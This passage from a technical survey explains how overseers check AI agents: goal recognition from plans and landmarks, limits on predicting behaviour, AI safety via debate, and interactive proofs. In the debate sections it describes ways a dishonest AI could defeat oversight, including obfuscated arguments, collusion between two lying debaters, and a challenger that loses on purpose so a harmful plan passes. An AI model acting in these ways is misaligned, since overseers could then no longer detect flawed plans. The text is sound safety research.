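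The running times in Ramírez and Geffner's experiments reflect the theory. In 2009 they tested an exact method on problems where an agent spells one of about 20 words with blocks, and it averaged 20 to 24 minutes per problem. They also tried a version without search, which builds a rough plan for each goal in polynomial time by ignoring that actions can make facts false, then counts how many of the observed actions are in that plan. This took less than 0.4 seconds. The overlap between its list of possible goals and the exact method's list averaged 74% to 94%, depending on how much of the agent's plan it was given. On a navigation task, the exact method took over half an hour, while the rough version took about 0.6 seconds and produced the same list whenever it was given at least 30% of the plan.

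Rough estimates of plan length are less reliable when few actions have been observed, because an error of a few moves can outweigh the evidence from one observed action. In the 2010 experiments, a greedy planner that stopped at the first plan it found cut the time for a 20-word problem from at least 20 minutes to 53 seconds. With 10% of the actions visible, an optimal planner always ranked the real word among the most likely ones, and the greedy planner never did. Each of these figures comes from only 15 problems.

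All of these methods need a list of candidate goals that includes the real one. If the real goal is missing, the recogniser still ranks the others. The benchmarks usually have between 2 and 20 candidates, but an agent whose goal could be any combination of 30 facts would have about a billion possible goals.

### Recognising goals from landmarks

A landmark is a fact that must be true at some point in every plan for a goal. If a robot can enter a locked room only with the key, "the robot has the key" is a landmark for every goal inside the room. Finding all the landmarks of a goal can be as hard as planning, but programs can quickly find a useful set.

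Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi (2019), in *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning*, use landmarks to recognise goals without running a planner. Their simpler score is roughly the share of a goal's landmarks that the agent has already reached. A second score gives more weight to landmarks that belong to few goals:

$$h(G) = \frac{\sum_{L \text{ reached}} 1/n(L)}{\sum_{L} 1/n(L)},$$

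where both sums run over the landmarks of $G$, and $n(L)$ is the number of candidate goals that have $L$ as a landmark. In one example the possible words are RED, BED and SAD, and the agent takes block E off block A and puts it on D. "E is on D" is a landmark for both RED and BED, so it counts for a half. "D is on the table" is a landmark for all three words and counts for a third. The scores come to 0.58 for RED, 0.42 for BED and 0.44 for SAD, and the agent is indeed spelling RED.

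Pereira and colleagues tested the scores on thousands of problems from 15 planning domains. Recognition with landmarks never took more than a second, including the time to find the landmarks. The fast version of the 2009 method took up to 25 seconds, and the 2010 method took up to about 20 minutes, which was the time limit for each run. On one task with cranes and containers, recognition with landmarks was about 2,900 times faster than the 2010 method.

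The overseer does less work than the planner here because it only compares a few goals, without finding a plan for any of them. But speed and accuracy depend on how precise an answer the overseer wants. The recogniser can return only the goal with the best score, or every goal within 20 percentage points of the best. The table covers 1,076 problems with blocks and 20 possible goals. Each entry gives the share of problems in which the answer included the real goal, with the average number of goals returned in brackets.

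| Share of the plan seen | Landmarks, best score only | Landmarks, within 20 points | 2009 method, fast version | 2010 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% (1.1) | 86% (8.9) | 87% (7.8) | 41% (11.4) |
| 50% | 65% (1.1) | 99% (6.1) | 98% (2.6) | 84% (7.2) |
| 100% | 100% (1.1) | 100% (2.5) | 100% (1.5) | 95% (8.7) |
| Average time | 0.1–0.2 s | 0.2–0.3 s | 1–6 s | about 21 min |

An accuracy of 86% is less impressive when the answer contains nearly nine of the 20 goals. The fast version of the 2009 method lists fewer goals here at about the same accuracy, so the main advantage of landmarks on this task is speed. On Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, landmarks are also more precise. With half the plan visible and a margin of 10 points, they find the real goal 88% of the time with 1.8 goals per answer, while the 2009 method finds it 89% of the time with 4.2. The time limit probably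 explains much of the 2010 method's low accuracy.

Landmarks are least useful when the overseer sees 30% of the plan or less, since few of the visible actions then reach a landmark. They also help only when the goal forces the agent through particular states. On the open seven by seven grid, the robot can avoid any single square between the start and its destination, so landmarks of this kind give no information until it arrives. Errors in the observations affect planner-based methods more than landmark methods. When Pereira and colleagues inserted two random actions into each sequence, the accuracy of the 2009 and 2010 methods fell as low as 4.4% and 3.3% in one domain, because a plan that has to include a meaningless action is long for every goal.

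### Recognising destinations from distances

For an agent that only travels, Masters and Sardina show that the overseer can ignore the route. Suppose the agent has made $m$ moves from its start $s$ and is now at $n$, and let $d(x,y)$ be the shortest distance between two places. The extra cost for a destination $G$ is

$$m + d(n,G) - d(s,G).$$

Since $m$ is the same for every destination, only the other two terms affect the ranking. For the robot at (0,3), they give $9 - 6 = 3$ for A and $9 - 12 = -3$ for B, a difference of 6, as before. At (3,0), A and B tie at −3.

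An airport guard can therefore rank the boarding gates using only a passenger's entrance and current position, and doesn't need to know whether the passenger bought a newspaper on the way. A map has few enough places to list, so if the guard knows the entrances and gates in advance, a computer can store the ranking for every position. Each answer then takes one lookup.

The overseer can also work out in advance where to look. Masters and Sardina define a radius around each destination within which that destination is certain to be the most probable. With two destinations and distances that are the same in both directions, the triangle inequality shows that $G$ ranks above $H$ whenever

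$$d(n,G) < \tfrac12\left(d(G,H) + d(s,G) - d(s,H)\right).$$

For B the right-hand side is $\tfrac12(6 + 12 - 6) = 6$, so a robot less than six moves from B is probably going there. A lies on a shortest route to B, so for A the right-hand side is 0 and no position guarantees that A is the more probable destination.

This ranking uses the simpler cost difference from 2009. Masters and Sardina prove that it gives the same result as the 2010 formula unless every optimal plan for a goal contains the observations, and that it takes less than half the time. That exception applies to A when the robot moves right, so the cost difference gives a tie where the 2010 formula gives 64%.

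Other researchers have reduced the planning needed to recognize the goals of agents that do more than travel on a fixed map. According to *Cost-Based Goal Recognition Meets Deep Learning* (2019), even planners that settle for imperfect plans are too slow for most real-time uses, so computing plan costs in advance is more practical. Recognizing the goal of a robot that must avoid collisions is harder, since computing the probability of one observation under one goal can take many minutes. *Real-time goal recognition using approximations in Euclidean space* (2023) presents a method that makes no planner calls while the robot is moving. When actions have uncertain outcomes, the method in *Temporally Extended Goal Recognition in Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Domain Models* (2023) needs one planner call per goal instead of two, though each call must produce a policy instead of a plan. *Goal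 Recognition via Linear Programming* estimates plan costs with linear programs.

### Making the agent easier to read

A cooperative agent can make its goal easier to recognise, but this may make its next action harder to predict. In 2013, Anca Dragan, Kenton Lee and Siddhartha Srinivasa distinguished predictable robot motion, which matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, from legible motion, which lets an observer who doesn't know the goal infer it quickly. A robot arm reaching for one of two cups standing side by side can be more legible if it swings out to the side, away from the other cup. An observer who already knew which cup it was reaching for would expect it to move straight towards that cup.

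An agent can make its plan more legible, meaning that its goal is easier to recognize, without taking a longer route. If the robot on the grid is going to B, a first step up raises the probability of B to 81% under the 2010 formula, while a first step right lowers it to 36%, though both steps lie on shortest routes. In *Action Selection for Transparent Planning*, MacNally, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2018) built a planner that chooses its actions to reveal its goal to an observer. For three different models of the observer, it conveyed the goal faster than planners that only pursued the goal. Persiani and Hellström, in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, extend legibility to classical planning problems in general, without special planners.

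The overseer can also change the agent's surroundings to make its goal easier to recognise, which Sarah Keren, Avigdor Gal and Erez Karpas called goal recognition design in 2014. They measured how long an agent on an optimal route can keep its goal ambiguous. On the grid the longest ambiguous stretch is six moves, the whole of the shortest route to A, because a robot going to B may take the same six steps before turning upward. If the overseer builds a wall between (6,0) and (6,1), a robot taking a shortest route to B must leave the bottom row earlier, and the ambiguous stretch falls to five moves. Each further wall, added from right to left, removes one more move. With six walls the first move reveals the goal, and the shortest routes to A and B are still 6 and 12 moves long. The overseer plans the walls once and afterwards only has to observe the robot's first move.

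Agents that choose ambiguous routes make recognition less accurate. In *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents* (Masters and Sardina, 2019), the recogniser measures how far the agent's behaviour departs from an efficient plan, and its confidence falls as the departure grows. This guards against overconfidence when an agent behaves oddly, but it can't help with a robot that goes to B along the bottom row, because every step is on a shortest route.

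### Behaviour in new conditions

An overseer who knows an agent's goal may still be unable to predict what the agent will do in new conditions. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out what an overseer can infer about this from past behaviour. They assume that the overseer knows the goal and that the agent picks the decision with the best expected result according to its own causal model of the world. They also assume that this model correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the conditions seen so far, and that the overseer has seen those effects too.

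One of their examples is an AI system that chooses between two treatments. There are five equally common types of patient, which nobody can tell apart. Types 1 and 4 have a particular blood pressure level, $z$.

Treatment 1 cures types 1, 2 and 4, which make up 60% of patients, and treatment 0 cures types 3 and 4, which make up 40%, so the system prescribes treatment 1.

Now a hospital wants to use the system for patients who also take a second drug, which brings everyone's blood pressure to $z$. Nobody has seen how types 2, 3 and 5 respond to either treatment at that level. In one causal model that fits all the data, treatment 1 now cures 80% of patients and treatment 0 cures 20%. In another that fits equally well, treatment 1 cures 40% and treatment 0 cures 80%. A system with the first model will prescribe treatment 1, and a system with the second will prescribe treatment 0. More computing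 power wouldn't help the overseer, because the overseer can't tell from the data which model the system has.

Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when past behaviour rules out a decision after a change of this kind. Let $q$ be the share of patients who already had blood pressure $z$, and let $s_1$ and $s_0$ be the cure rates of the two treatments among them. In this example, the overseer can rule out treatment 0 if and only if

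$$q\,(s_1 - s_0) > 1 - q.$$

The right-hand side covers the worst case, in which treatment 0 cures all the other patients and treatment 1 cures none of them. Here $s_1$ is 100% and $s_0$ is 50%, so more than two thirds of the patients would need to have had blood pressure $z$ already, but only 40% did. Past behaviour is a good guide only when the new conditions were already common.

The overseer can conclude even less if the system learns that something has changed and the overseer doesn't know how. Bellot and colleagues prove that the overseer then can't rule out any decision, however much past behaviour it has seen. Knowing the share of new patients with blood pressure $z$ helps a little, but in a version of the example where that share rises from 40% to 90% for unknown reasons, the system could still choose either treatment.

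These results assume that the overseer knows the agent's goal. If the agent is pursuing something else, and the overseer knows nothing about how that relates to the measured result, past behaviour again rules out nothing. If the agent's actual goal usually agrees with the measured result, the overseer can still narrow the possibilities, though by less. Some of the agent's beliefs stay hidden even when the overseer knows its goal. For example, no record of its decisions can show whether it believes a patient would have done equally well as a member of another group, which is one definition of fairness.

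An overseer can learn more by watching the agent in more varied conditions. Bellot and colleagues show that data from several environments give tighter limits. In the drug example, a trial with patients who take the second drug would settle the question. The overseer could also try to read the agent's model or plan from its network's internal activity, which may differ between two agents that have so far behaved identically.

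## Checking through debate between two AI systems

An overseer who can't find the mistakes in a plan could ask a second AI system to look for them. The second system may be mistaken or dishonest too, so the overseer needs a way to decide between the two without redoing their work. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a game for this purpose. Two systems see the same question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, and a human judge then picks one winner, the system that said the most useful true things. Developers train both systems to win, and afterwards they can ask for an answer without holding a debate.

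In one example, a judge asks two AI systems where to go on holiday. The first says Alaska and the second says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and the second replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. If the first system then switched to Hawaii, it would lose, because Bali only had to be better than Alaska. The full case for an answer is a huge tree of arguments and counterarguments, and a debate follows a single branch. If both sides always give their best reply, that branch is evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, an amateur can judge two Go professionals by watching one game and counting the score.

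### Why a weak judge can settle hard questions

For their main theorem, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a program $H$ that runs in polynomial time and makes no errors. Suppose one debater, the defender, argues that the answer to a question $q$ is yes, and the other, the challenger, argues that it is no. They take turns making statements $x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots$, and $H$ then names the winner. The defender can force a win exactly when

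$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots) = 1.$$

The defender has an opening statement after which it can answer every reply the challenger might make, turn by turn, until $H$ accepts.

A polynomial-time judge who hears no statements can settle only questions in P. If the defender makes one statement, that statement can be a certificate, so the judge can settle any question in NP. Each further statement adds a level of the polynomial hierarchy. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the size of the question, the judge can settle any question in PSPACE. STRIPS planning is in PSPACE, so the judge can settle any STRIPS planning question by listening to two perfect debaters. This includes claims such as "no plan exists" and "no shorter plan exists", which have no known short certificates.

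The Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks shows how such a debate can run. The shortest plan has 1,048,575 moves, or $2^{20}$ steps with a pause added at the end. Suppose the arm's controller has produced a list of this length in which move 700,000 illegally puts disk 6 on top of disk 1. The defender claims that following the list moves the tower to the right-hand peg. The judge can look up any move but has no time to follow the whole list.

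The defender first has to name the position halfway through, after 524,288 steps. The list is correct up to that point, so the defender gives the true position, with the largest disk on the right-hand peg and the other nineteen on the middle peg. The challenger has replayed the list and knows the mistake comes later, so it disputes the second half. The defender then has to name the position after 786,432 steps. The list includes an illegal move by that point, so the challenger disputes the stretch from 524,288 to 786,432, whatever position the defender names.

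Each round halves the disputed stretch. After 20 rounds only the step from position 699,999 to position 700,000 is left. The judge looks up the move, sees disk 6 go onto disk 1, and decides for the challenger.

A defender making a false claim can't avoid detection by lying about an earlier position. If its claims about both halves of a stretch were true, its claim about the whole stretch would be too. So when the claim about the whole is false, the claim about at least one half is also false. A challenger that always picks such a half ends at a single step where the defender's claim is false. If the list is correct, an honest defender names the true positions, and every step the challenger could pick will pass.

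With 273 facts per position, the 20 halfway positions take up about 5,500 bits. A computer could check this list in about a second without any debate, so the saving matters most when each step needs human judgement. At one minute per step, a person would need two years without a break to check the whole list, but only a minute to check the disputed step. The debaters save no work, because an honest defender has to run the plan once to know the positions, and an honest challenger that replays every disputed stretch goes through about two million steps.

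The challenger's task is much harder if the defender has no list and claims only that some plan exists. The debate then follows the halving in Bylander's proof that planning is in PSPACE, except that the defender supplies the halfway state. With 273 facts, 273 rounds are enough, since a shortest plan has fewer than $2^{273}$ actions. But to pick a false half, the challenger has to know whether any route leads from the start to the halfway state, and whether any leads from there to the goal. Each of these is a planning problem that can be as hard as the original. This difficulty doesn't arise in the theorem because it assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power.

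Debate can also settle exact questions about policies. Irving and colleagues describe a debate about how many prime numbers lie below $2^n$, in which the defender splits the total into two counts and the challenger picks the one it disputes. The same method works for a robot arm whose run depends on a hundred coin flips. The defender states how many of the $2^{100}$ sequences lead to success and splits this count by the result of the first flip. The challenger picks the count it disputes, the defender splits that one by the second flip, and so on. Over 100 rounds, the judge checks 100 additions, then replays one run. But an honest defender has to know the exact counts, and computing them is PP-hard.

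### How little the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) works out the smallest number of bits a judge must read. In its protocol, the defender writes down the output of every logic gate in the computation that decides the question. The challenger then names one gate whose output doesn't follow from its two inputs. The judge reads that gate's number, output and two inputs, which takes $\log_2 m + 3$ bits for a circuit of $m$ gates. If checking the million-move plan takes a billion gates, the judge reads 33 bits.

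A judge can decide a problem by reading $O(\log n)$ bits, where $n$ is the length of the input, exactly when the problem is in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE with a short hint added for each input length. If the answer depends on every bit of the input, the judge must read at least about $\log_2 n$ bits, because a judge who reads $\ell$ bits, choosing each one after seeing the last, can look in fewer than $2^\ell$ different places over all possible debates. Choosing the places at random lowers this minimum by at most about three bits.

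For an input of a million bits, Brown-Cohen and colleagues put the minimum the judge must read at around 20 bits. If the problem needs a circuit of $n^2$ gates, where $n$ is the length of the input, the judge would read 43 bits with this protocol, which is still very little. The result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that everyone knows the judge's decision procedure gate by gate, but nobody can write down such a circuit for a person's judgement.

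### Errors that the challenger cannot locate

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano tested debate by having people argue about physics problems. They found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument that both sides know is wrong, although neither knows where the error is. They call this an obfuscated argument.

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A fast test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody has published its factors. A dishonest defender claims that it is prime and gives two reasons: it has no factor between 1 and some number $X$, and it has no factor between $X$ and the number itself. The challenger knows that at least one of these claims is false. If it could always tell which, it could find a factor by repeatedly splitting the range.

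The defender can argue for a false claim $F$ using a statement $A$ that, as far as either side knows, is equally likely to be true or false, so it doesn't need a famous hard problem. The defender makes two claims, "$A$" and "$A$ implies $F$". Exactly one of them is false, and neither debater knows which. The defender can split each of them again in a similar way. After 20 rounds there are about a million claims, and one of them is false. A challenger that picks one of the two claims at random in each round has about one chance in a million of ending at the false one.

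The judge can't rely on a challenger who says "one of these is false, but I don't know which", because a dishonest challenger can say the same about a sound argument. Checking individual steps is unlikely to expose an obfuscated argument, because almost all of its steps are correct. Barnes and Christiano think a judge could recognize the obfuscation in the RSA example, because ruling out factors is plainly harder than testing whether a number is prime. They saw no such clue in their physics debates, which included problems about melting icebergs and a ball on a string. An expert may know the right answer from long experience with similar problems, but that experience may not help them find the flaw in a long argument written for a layperson.

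The million-move list avoids this problem because the challenger can replay it. The problem arises when the argument is larger than anything the debaters can compute. The PSPACE theorem was attractive because it covered such arguments. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debaters limited to polynomial time can establish only claims in MA, a class that resembles NP except that the checker may use randomness and has a small chance of error. Debate between such debaters therefore settles roughly the questions for which they could write out and check a full certificate, although the judge may still read only a small part of it.

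### Debates in which honesty takes a limited amount of work

One response is to accept this limit and minimise the judge's share of the work. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) define a protocol by the time honest debaters need, the time the judge needs, and the number of questions the judge puts to an oracle. The oracle represents human judgement and other outside information, such as a camera image or a search result. If the true answer is yes, an honest defender must win with probability at least $c > 1/2$. If it is no, an honest challenger must keep the defender's probability of winning to at most $s < 1/2$. Both conditions must hold even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power.

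A debate protocol is doubly efficient if honest debaters need only polynomial time and the judge needs far less, ideally with a fixed number of oracle questions. The midpoint debate achieves this. For a computation that takes $T$ steps and $S$ bits of memory, honest debaters need time proportional to $T \log T$, and the judge needs time proportional to $S \log T$ and a fixed number of oracle questions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use two competing debaters because the classical theorems about checking a single untrusted prover fail in general when part of the computation is a black box like human judgement.

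In a second protocol, the defender writes out every step at once, which removes the dependence on memory. The challenger names the first step it considers wrong, and the judge reads only that step and the few entries it depends on. The protocol also applies when an AI system proposes a plan and argues at length that the plan will work. If a person could confirm the argument by reading all of it, a debate lets them read a single step instead.

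Uncertain outcomes need a different method. A dishonest defender could describe a thousand lifts by a gripper that slips one time in ten, and claim that every lift succeeded. Each success is plausible on its own, but the chance of a thousand in a row is about $10^{-46}$. Irving and colleagues had left this problem open. In the solution from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the defender states a probability for each event, here 90%. Each debater then supplies a random number between 0 and 1, generated by a separate copy that can't see the other number. The debaters add the two numbers and keep only the fractional part, and the lift succeeds if the result is at most 0.9. The result is random as long as one debater generates its number honestly, so neither side can choose the outcomes. The challenger may stop the debate at any step to dispute the stated probability, which the judge then checks by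 querying the oracle many times.

The number of repetitions depends on the computation's sensitivity $K$, defined so that changing every oracle probability by at most $\varepsilon$ changes the chance that the final answer is yes by at most $K\varepsilon$. The judge needs on the order of $K^2$ oracle questions, however long the computation is, but the constant factor can be large. When $K$ is 1, the published protocol has the judge check the stated probability against an estimate to within 1/600, which takes about 20 million questions by the protocol's formula. People could not answer that many, although a better analysis might lower the number.

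The guarantee covers only arguments that the debaters can write out in full and that a person could in principle check from beginning to end. A programmer under this rule would have to document why every line of code is correct before anyone questioned it. Honest debaters also have to predict human judgements accurately, because they consult the same oracle at every step.

### Arguments that survive a few errors

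Prover-estimator debate is designed to make longer arguments usable again by giving the challenger an easier task. It first appeared in 2025, and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) corrected an error in the main theorem. The defender, called the prover, splits its claim into $q$ subclaims. The challenger, called the estimator, only has to say how likely each combination of true and false subclaims is. The prover then picks one subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. The debate continues with that subclaim for $d$ rounds, until a person can judge it directly.

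Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each subclaim a 10% chance of being false. The prover will probably pick a true subclaim, for which the estimate is off by ten percentage points. After another split of the same kind, the error is about one point. The prover's reward is proportional to the errors it identifies, so it gets very little and the estimator wins.

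The protocol protects an honest prover from an estimator that doubts everything only if the prover's argument is stable. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability $\rho\varepsilon$ of being wrong. For example, an argument might conclude that most studies find a drug effective because two thirds of them do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn that conclusion, so $\rho$ is 4. A delivery plan that sends twelve robots when three arrivals are enough is more stable. It fails only if at least ten of the twelve subclaims "this robot will arrive" are false, so $\rho$ is 1.2.

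Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover with a stable argument receives an average reward of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ if it knows the answers to all its subclaims. For any prover that is sometimes wrong, some estimator can keep the prover's reward lower, using a limited multiple of the prover's computation. Without a stable argument, the judge may reject a true claim but is still protected against false ones.

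These guarantees have practical limits. The bound on the estimator's size includes a factor of $2^{3q}$, so the prover can use only a few subclaims at a time. The right estimator also depends on the prover's strategy, and the proof constructs it using correct answers that nobody would have. The theorem shows that a good estimator exists, but training would have to find one. The theorem also protects the judge only on average over many questions.

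Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, removed the last two restrictions with a simpler protocol. The defender splits its claim into subclaims and says which are true. The challenger gives each subclaim a weight $t_i \ge 0$, chosen to solve

$$\rho = \min \sum_i t_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i \in B} t_i \ge 1$$

for every set $B$ of subclaims whose reversal would change the conclusion. If $\rho$ exceeds an agreed limit, the argument is too fragile and the defender loses. Otherwise the challenger picks subclaim $i$ with probability $t_i/\rho$, and the debate continues there.

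If the conclusion is false, reversing all the defender's wrong answers would change it. Those answers therefore form one of the sets $B$, with a total weight of at least 1, so the challenger picks a wrong answer with probability at least $1/\rho$, even without knowing which answers are wrong. Over $d$ rounds, the chance of ending at a false claim is at least $\rho^{-d}$, and the debaters can repeat the debate until at least one run has almost certainly ended at a false claim.

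Suppose a claim depends on a majority of 99 papers, and the defender says that 66 of them support it. If the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 don't support it, so picking one of the 66 at random finds an unsupportive paper about a quarter of the time. If each paper depends on 99 pieces of evidence in the same way, and each of those on 99 more, there are 970,299 pieces of evidence at the lowest level. About 270 debates, each making a random choice at every level, would expose a false claim with 99% probability. If the defender said that only 50 of the 99 papers supported the claim, a single wrong one would overturn it, and the challenger could object that the argument is too fragile.

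The claim that a plan's moves are all legal is fragile in this sense. A claim that two halves are both correct has a $\rho$ of 2, so over 20 rounds a challenger that can't locate the bad move would need $2^{20}$, or about a million, debates. Li and colleagues prove that under any protocol that treats human judgement as a black box, the judge and an honest challenger together need on the order of $\rho^d$ oracle questions when every split has a sensitivity of at least $\rho$. A planner can avoid this limit by giving a plan the challenger can replay, or by including enough backups that a few failures don't matter.

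The protocols make the following assumptions.

| Protocol | Judge | Honest debaters | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original debate (2018) | Error-free, polynomial time | Unlimited computing power | Anything in PSPACE |
| Debate with few bits read (2026) | A known circuit | Unlimited computing power | Anything in PSPACE/poly |
| Doubly-efficient debate (2023) | Can consult human judgement, which may be random but not systematically wrong | About the work of the original computation, and accurate predictions of human judgement | The full argument is short enough to write out |
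| Prover-estimator debate (corrected 2026) | Can consult correct human judgement at the end | A defender that knows all its subclaims, and a challenger with somewhat more computation | Stable arguments, with guarantees on average |
| Sensitivity-based debate (2026) | Can consult correct human judgement at the end | A defender that knows all its subclaims, and a challenger that can compute the weights | Stable arguments, with guarantees for every question |

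### When neither debater argues for the truth

These theorems all guarantee that an honest debater does well against any opponent. They don't cover debates in which both debaters are dishonest. In the Towers of Hanoi debate, a challenger that wants the bad list to pass only has to pick a half with no errors once. The judge then sees a legal move and approves the list.

Irving and colleagues rely on training to produce at least one honest debater. Neither system has to defend an assigned side, so both can give the same true answer. If one of them lies, the other can win by exposing the lie. Rewarding both debaters for appearing honest would weaken this incentive, because they could then agree on a consistent set of lies.

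The argument for debate depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which its proposers regard as an empirical question. In a first test, two programs debated which digit an image showed, and the judge was a classifier that saw only the pixels they revealed. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. The lying program had to name its false digit in advance. Without that rule, it could change its answer during the debate and did much better. Trials with people and language models are a harder test. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) connects arguments to a model of the world, whereas earlier theories of argument took the structure of arguments as given.

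Even if lies are easy to refute, training may not produce a debater that refutes them. Both systems could become honest and then lose the ability to expose lies because they no longer meet any. The first to start lying again would then win. A defender much stronger than its challenger may also tell lies that the challenger can't refute. Using two copies of one network makes the debaters equally strong, but if one copy can't recognise an error, the other probably can't either.

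An honest debater can also lose because of the judge. People tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe, and a judge may wrongly reject a premise of a sound argument. Debate also cannot settle a fact that the judge has no way to confirm, such as how a coin landed if nobody shows the judge the coin.

Systems are rewarded for exposing lies during training, but one with goals other than winning the debate might choose to lose so that a harmful plan gets through. This matters most after deployment, when users of doubly-efficient debate trust the defender's answer unless the challenger objects. No person judges the debate at that stage, so if the challenger stays silent, every answer is accepted.

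An overseer can test part of this assumption by inserting known errors into some plans and counting how many the challenger reports. If the challenger misses many, the overseer knows not to trust a plan just because the challenger reports no errors in it. If the challenger reports nearly all of them, the result is reassuring only if the inserted errors are as hard to find as real ones and the challenger can't tell the two apart.

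## Checking the claims of a single untrusted AI system

Debate protects the overseer only if one of the two systems exposes the other's errors. An interactive proof needs no second system. A powerful prover makes a claim, and a weak verifier asks the prover questions, some of them chosen at random, before accepting or rejecting the claim. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff, and independently László Babai, proposed such proofs in 1985.

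An interactive proof must be complete and sound. Completeness means that an honest prover can convince the verifier of any true claim. Soundness means that no prover, however powerful, can convince the verifier of a false claim except with a small probability. Even a probability of 1/3 is small enough, because the verifier can run the proof 40 times with fresh random choices, and a false claim then has less than one chance in $10^{19}$ of passing every time.

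Suppose the verifier is colour-blind and holds two balls, and the prover claims that one is red and the other green. The verifier hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and shows them again. The prover must say whether they have changed places. This is easy if the colours differ. If the balls are identical, the prover can only guess, and it has about one chance in a million of guessing right 20 times in a row.

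### How random numbers expose a false total

Many interactive proofs use the sum-check protocol, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised around 1990. It lets a verifier check a sum over exponentially many terms without adding them up.

Suppose a robot arm delivers a part if its first two lifts both hold, or if a backup gripper works. Let $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ be 1 if the first lift, the second lift and the backup succeed, and 0 if they fail. Then the polynomial

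$$p(x_1, x_2, x_3) = x_1x_2 + x_3 - x_1x_2x_3$$

equals 1 when the arm delivers the part and 0 when it doesn't. Five of the eight combinations lead to success, so the values of $p$ add up to 5.

A dishonest prover claims that the values of $p$ add up to 6. The verifier asks it to leave the first variable as $X$ and add up $p$ over the other two. The correct answer is $X + 2$, whose values at 0 and 1 are 2 and 3. The prover can't send this, because the verifier checks that the two values add up to the claimed total, and these add up to 5. It has to send a different line, such as $2X + 2$, whose values are 2 and 4.

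The verifier now picks a random whole number from 0 to 100, say 3, and sets $X$ to it. This doesn't correspond to a possible outcome of the lift, but the polynomial still has a value there. The prover's line gives 8 and the correct line gives 5. Two different lines meet at most once, so the verifier had at most a 1 in 101 chance of picking a number where they agree. The prover must then defend the claim that $p(3, x_2, x_3)$ adds up to 8 over the remaining variables, and the process repeats with $x_2$.

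| Round | Total the prover must defend | Correct line | Prover's line | Random number | Prover's value | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | $X + 2$ | $2X + 2$ | 3 | 8 | 5 |
| 2 | 8 | $3X + 1$ | $6X + 1$ | 4 | 25 | 13 |
| 3 | 25 | $12 - 11X$ | $X + 12$ | 2 | 14 | −10 |

After the third round there is nothing left to add up. The verifier works out $p(3, 4, 2) = 12 + 2 - 24 = -10$, sees that it isn't 14, and rejects. (The protocol does all its arithmetic modulo a prime, here 101, so −10 counts as 91.)

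For a polynomial in $n$ variables with degree at most $d$ in each, and a prime $q$, the verifier accepts a false total with probability at most $nd/q$. In the example this is about 3%. With a hundred coin flips, a degree of 100 and a prime near $2^{61}$, it is less than one in $10^{14}$, and the verifier reads a hundred short polynomials and evaluates $p$ once instead of replaying $2^{100}$ runs. The random numbers serve the same purpose as the challenger in a debate about such a count.

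### What the prover has to compute

Adi Shamir soon extended the method to statements that alternate between "some" and "every", and so proved that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of questions that a polynomial-time verifier can settle through an interactive proof. STRIPS planning is in PSPACE, so a single untrusted planner could in principle convince an overseer that no plan exists, or that no plan is shorter than its own.

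However, the prover can need far more time than the computation itself. In the original proofs, the prover's time grew as $2^{S^2}$ for a computation that uses $S$ bits of memory. A computation with 20 bits of memory, enough to number a million positions, may take only a million steps, but the prover would need about $10^{120}$.

*Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017; first version 2008) removes this obstacle for many computations. In its "doubly efficient" proofs, the honest prover's work is polynomial in the size of the original computation, and the verifier's is nearly linear in the length of the input.

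Their protocol treats the computation as a circuit of logic gates arranged in layers. The prover states the output, and a sum-check turns this into a claim about the layer below. The prover and verifier repeat this step until they reach a claim about the input, which the verifier can check directly. The verifier's work grows with the length of the input plus the number of layers, up to logarithmic factors, provided a short program can describe the circuit.

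Exhaustive searches suit this method because their circuits are wide and shallow. Suppose an overseer wants proof that no sequence of five commands, each from a list of 100, makes the arm drop a disk. There are ten billion sequences, but the circuit can test them all in parallel and combine the results in 34 more layers. The planner has to do the whole search, while the overseer's work depends mainly on the number of layers. The method saves much less work when the computation is a long chain of steps. If each of a million moves depends on the position before it, the obvious circuit has over a million layers, and checking the proof would save the overseer no work over following the moves directly.

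### Computations that ask a person

Some of an overseer's checks consult an oracle, such as a lawyer who decides whether to approve a clause in a contract. The sum-check fails for these checks because the verifier has to evaluate the polynomial at points like (3, 4, 2), and the lawyer can only judge clauses written in zeros and ones. In 1994 Richard Chang and colleagues proved that IP = PSPACE is false for almost all random oracles.

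No other protocol for a single prover can solve the problem in general. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) prove in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* that for some computations that take $t$ steps and consult a random oracle, every verifier must query the oracle a number of times proportional to $t$. This holds even if the verifier can question the prover at length, and even if dishonest provers have limited computing power.

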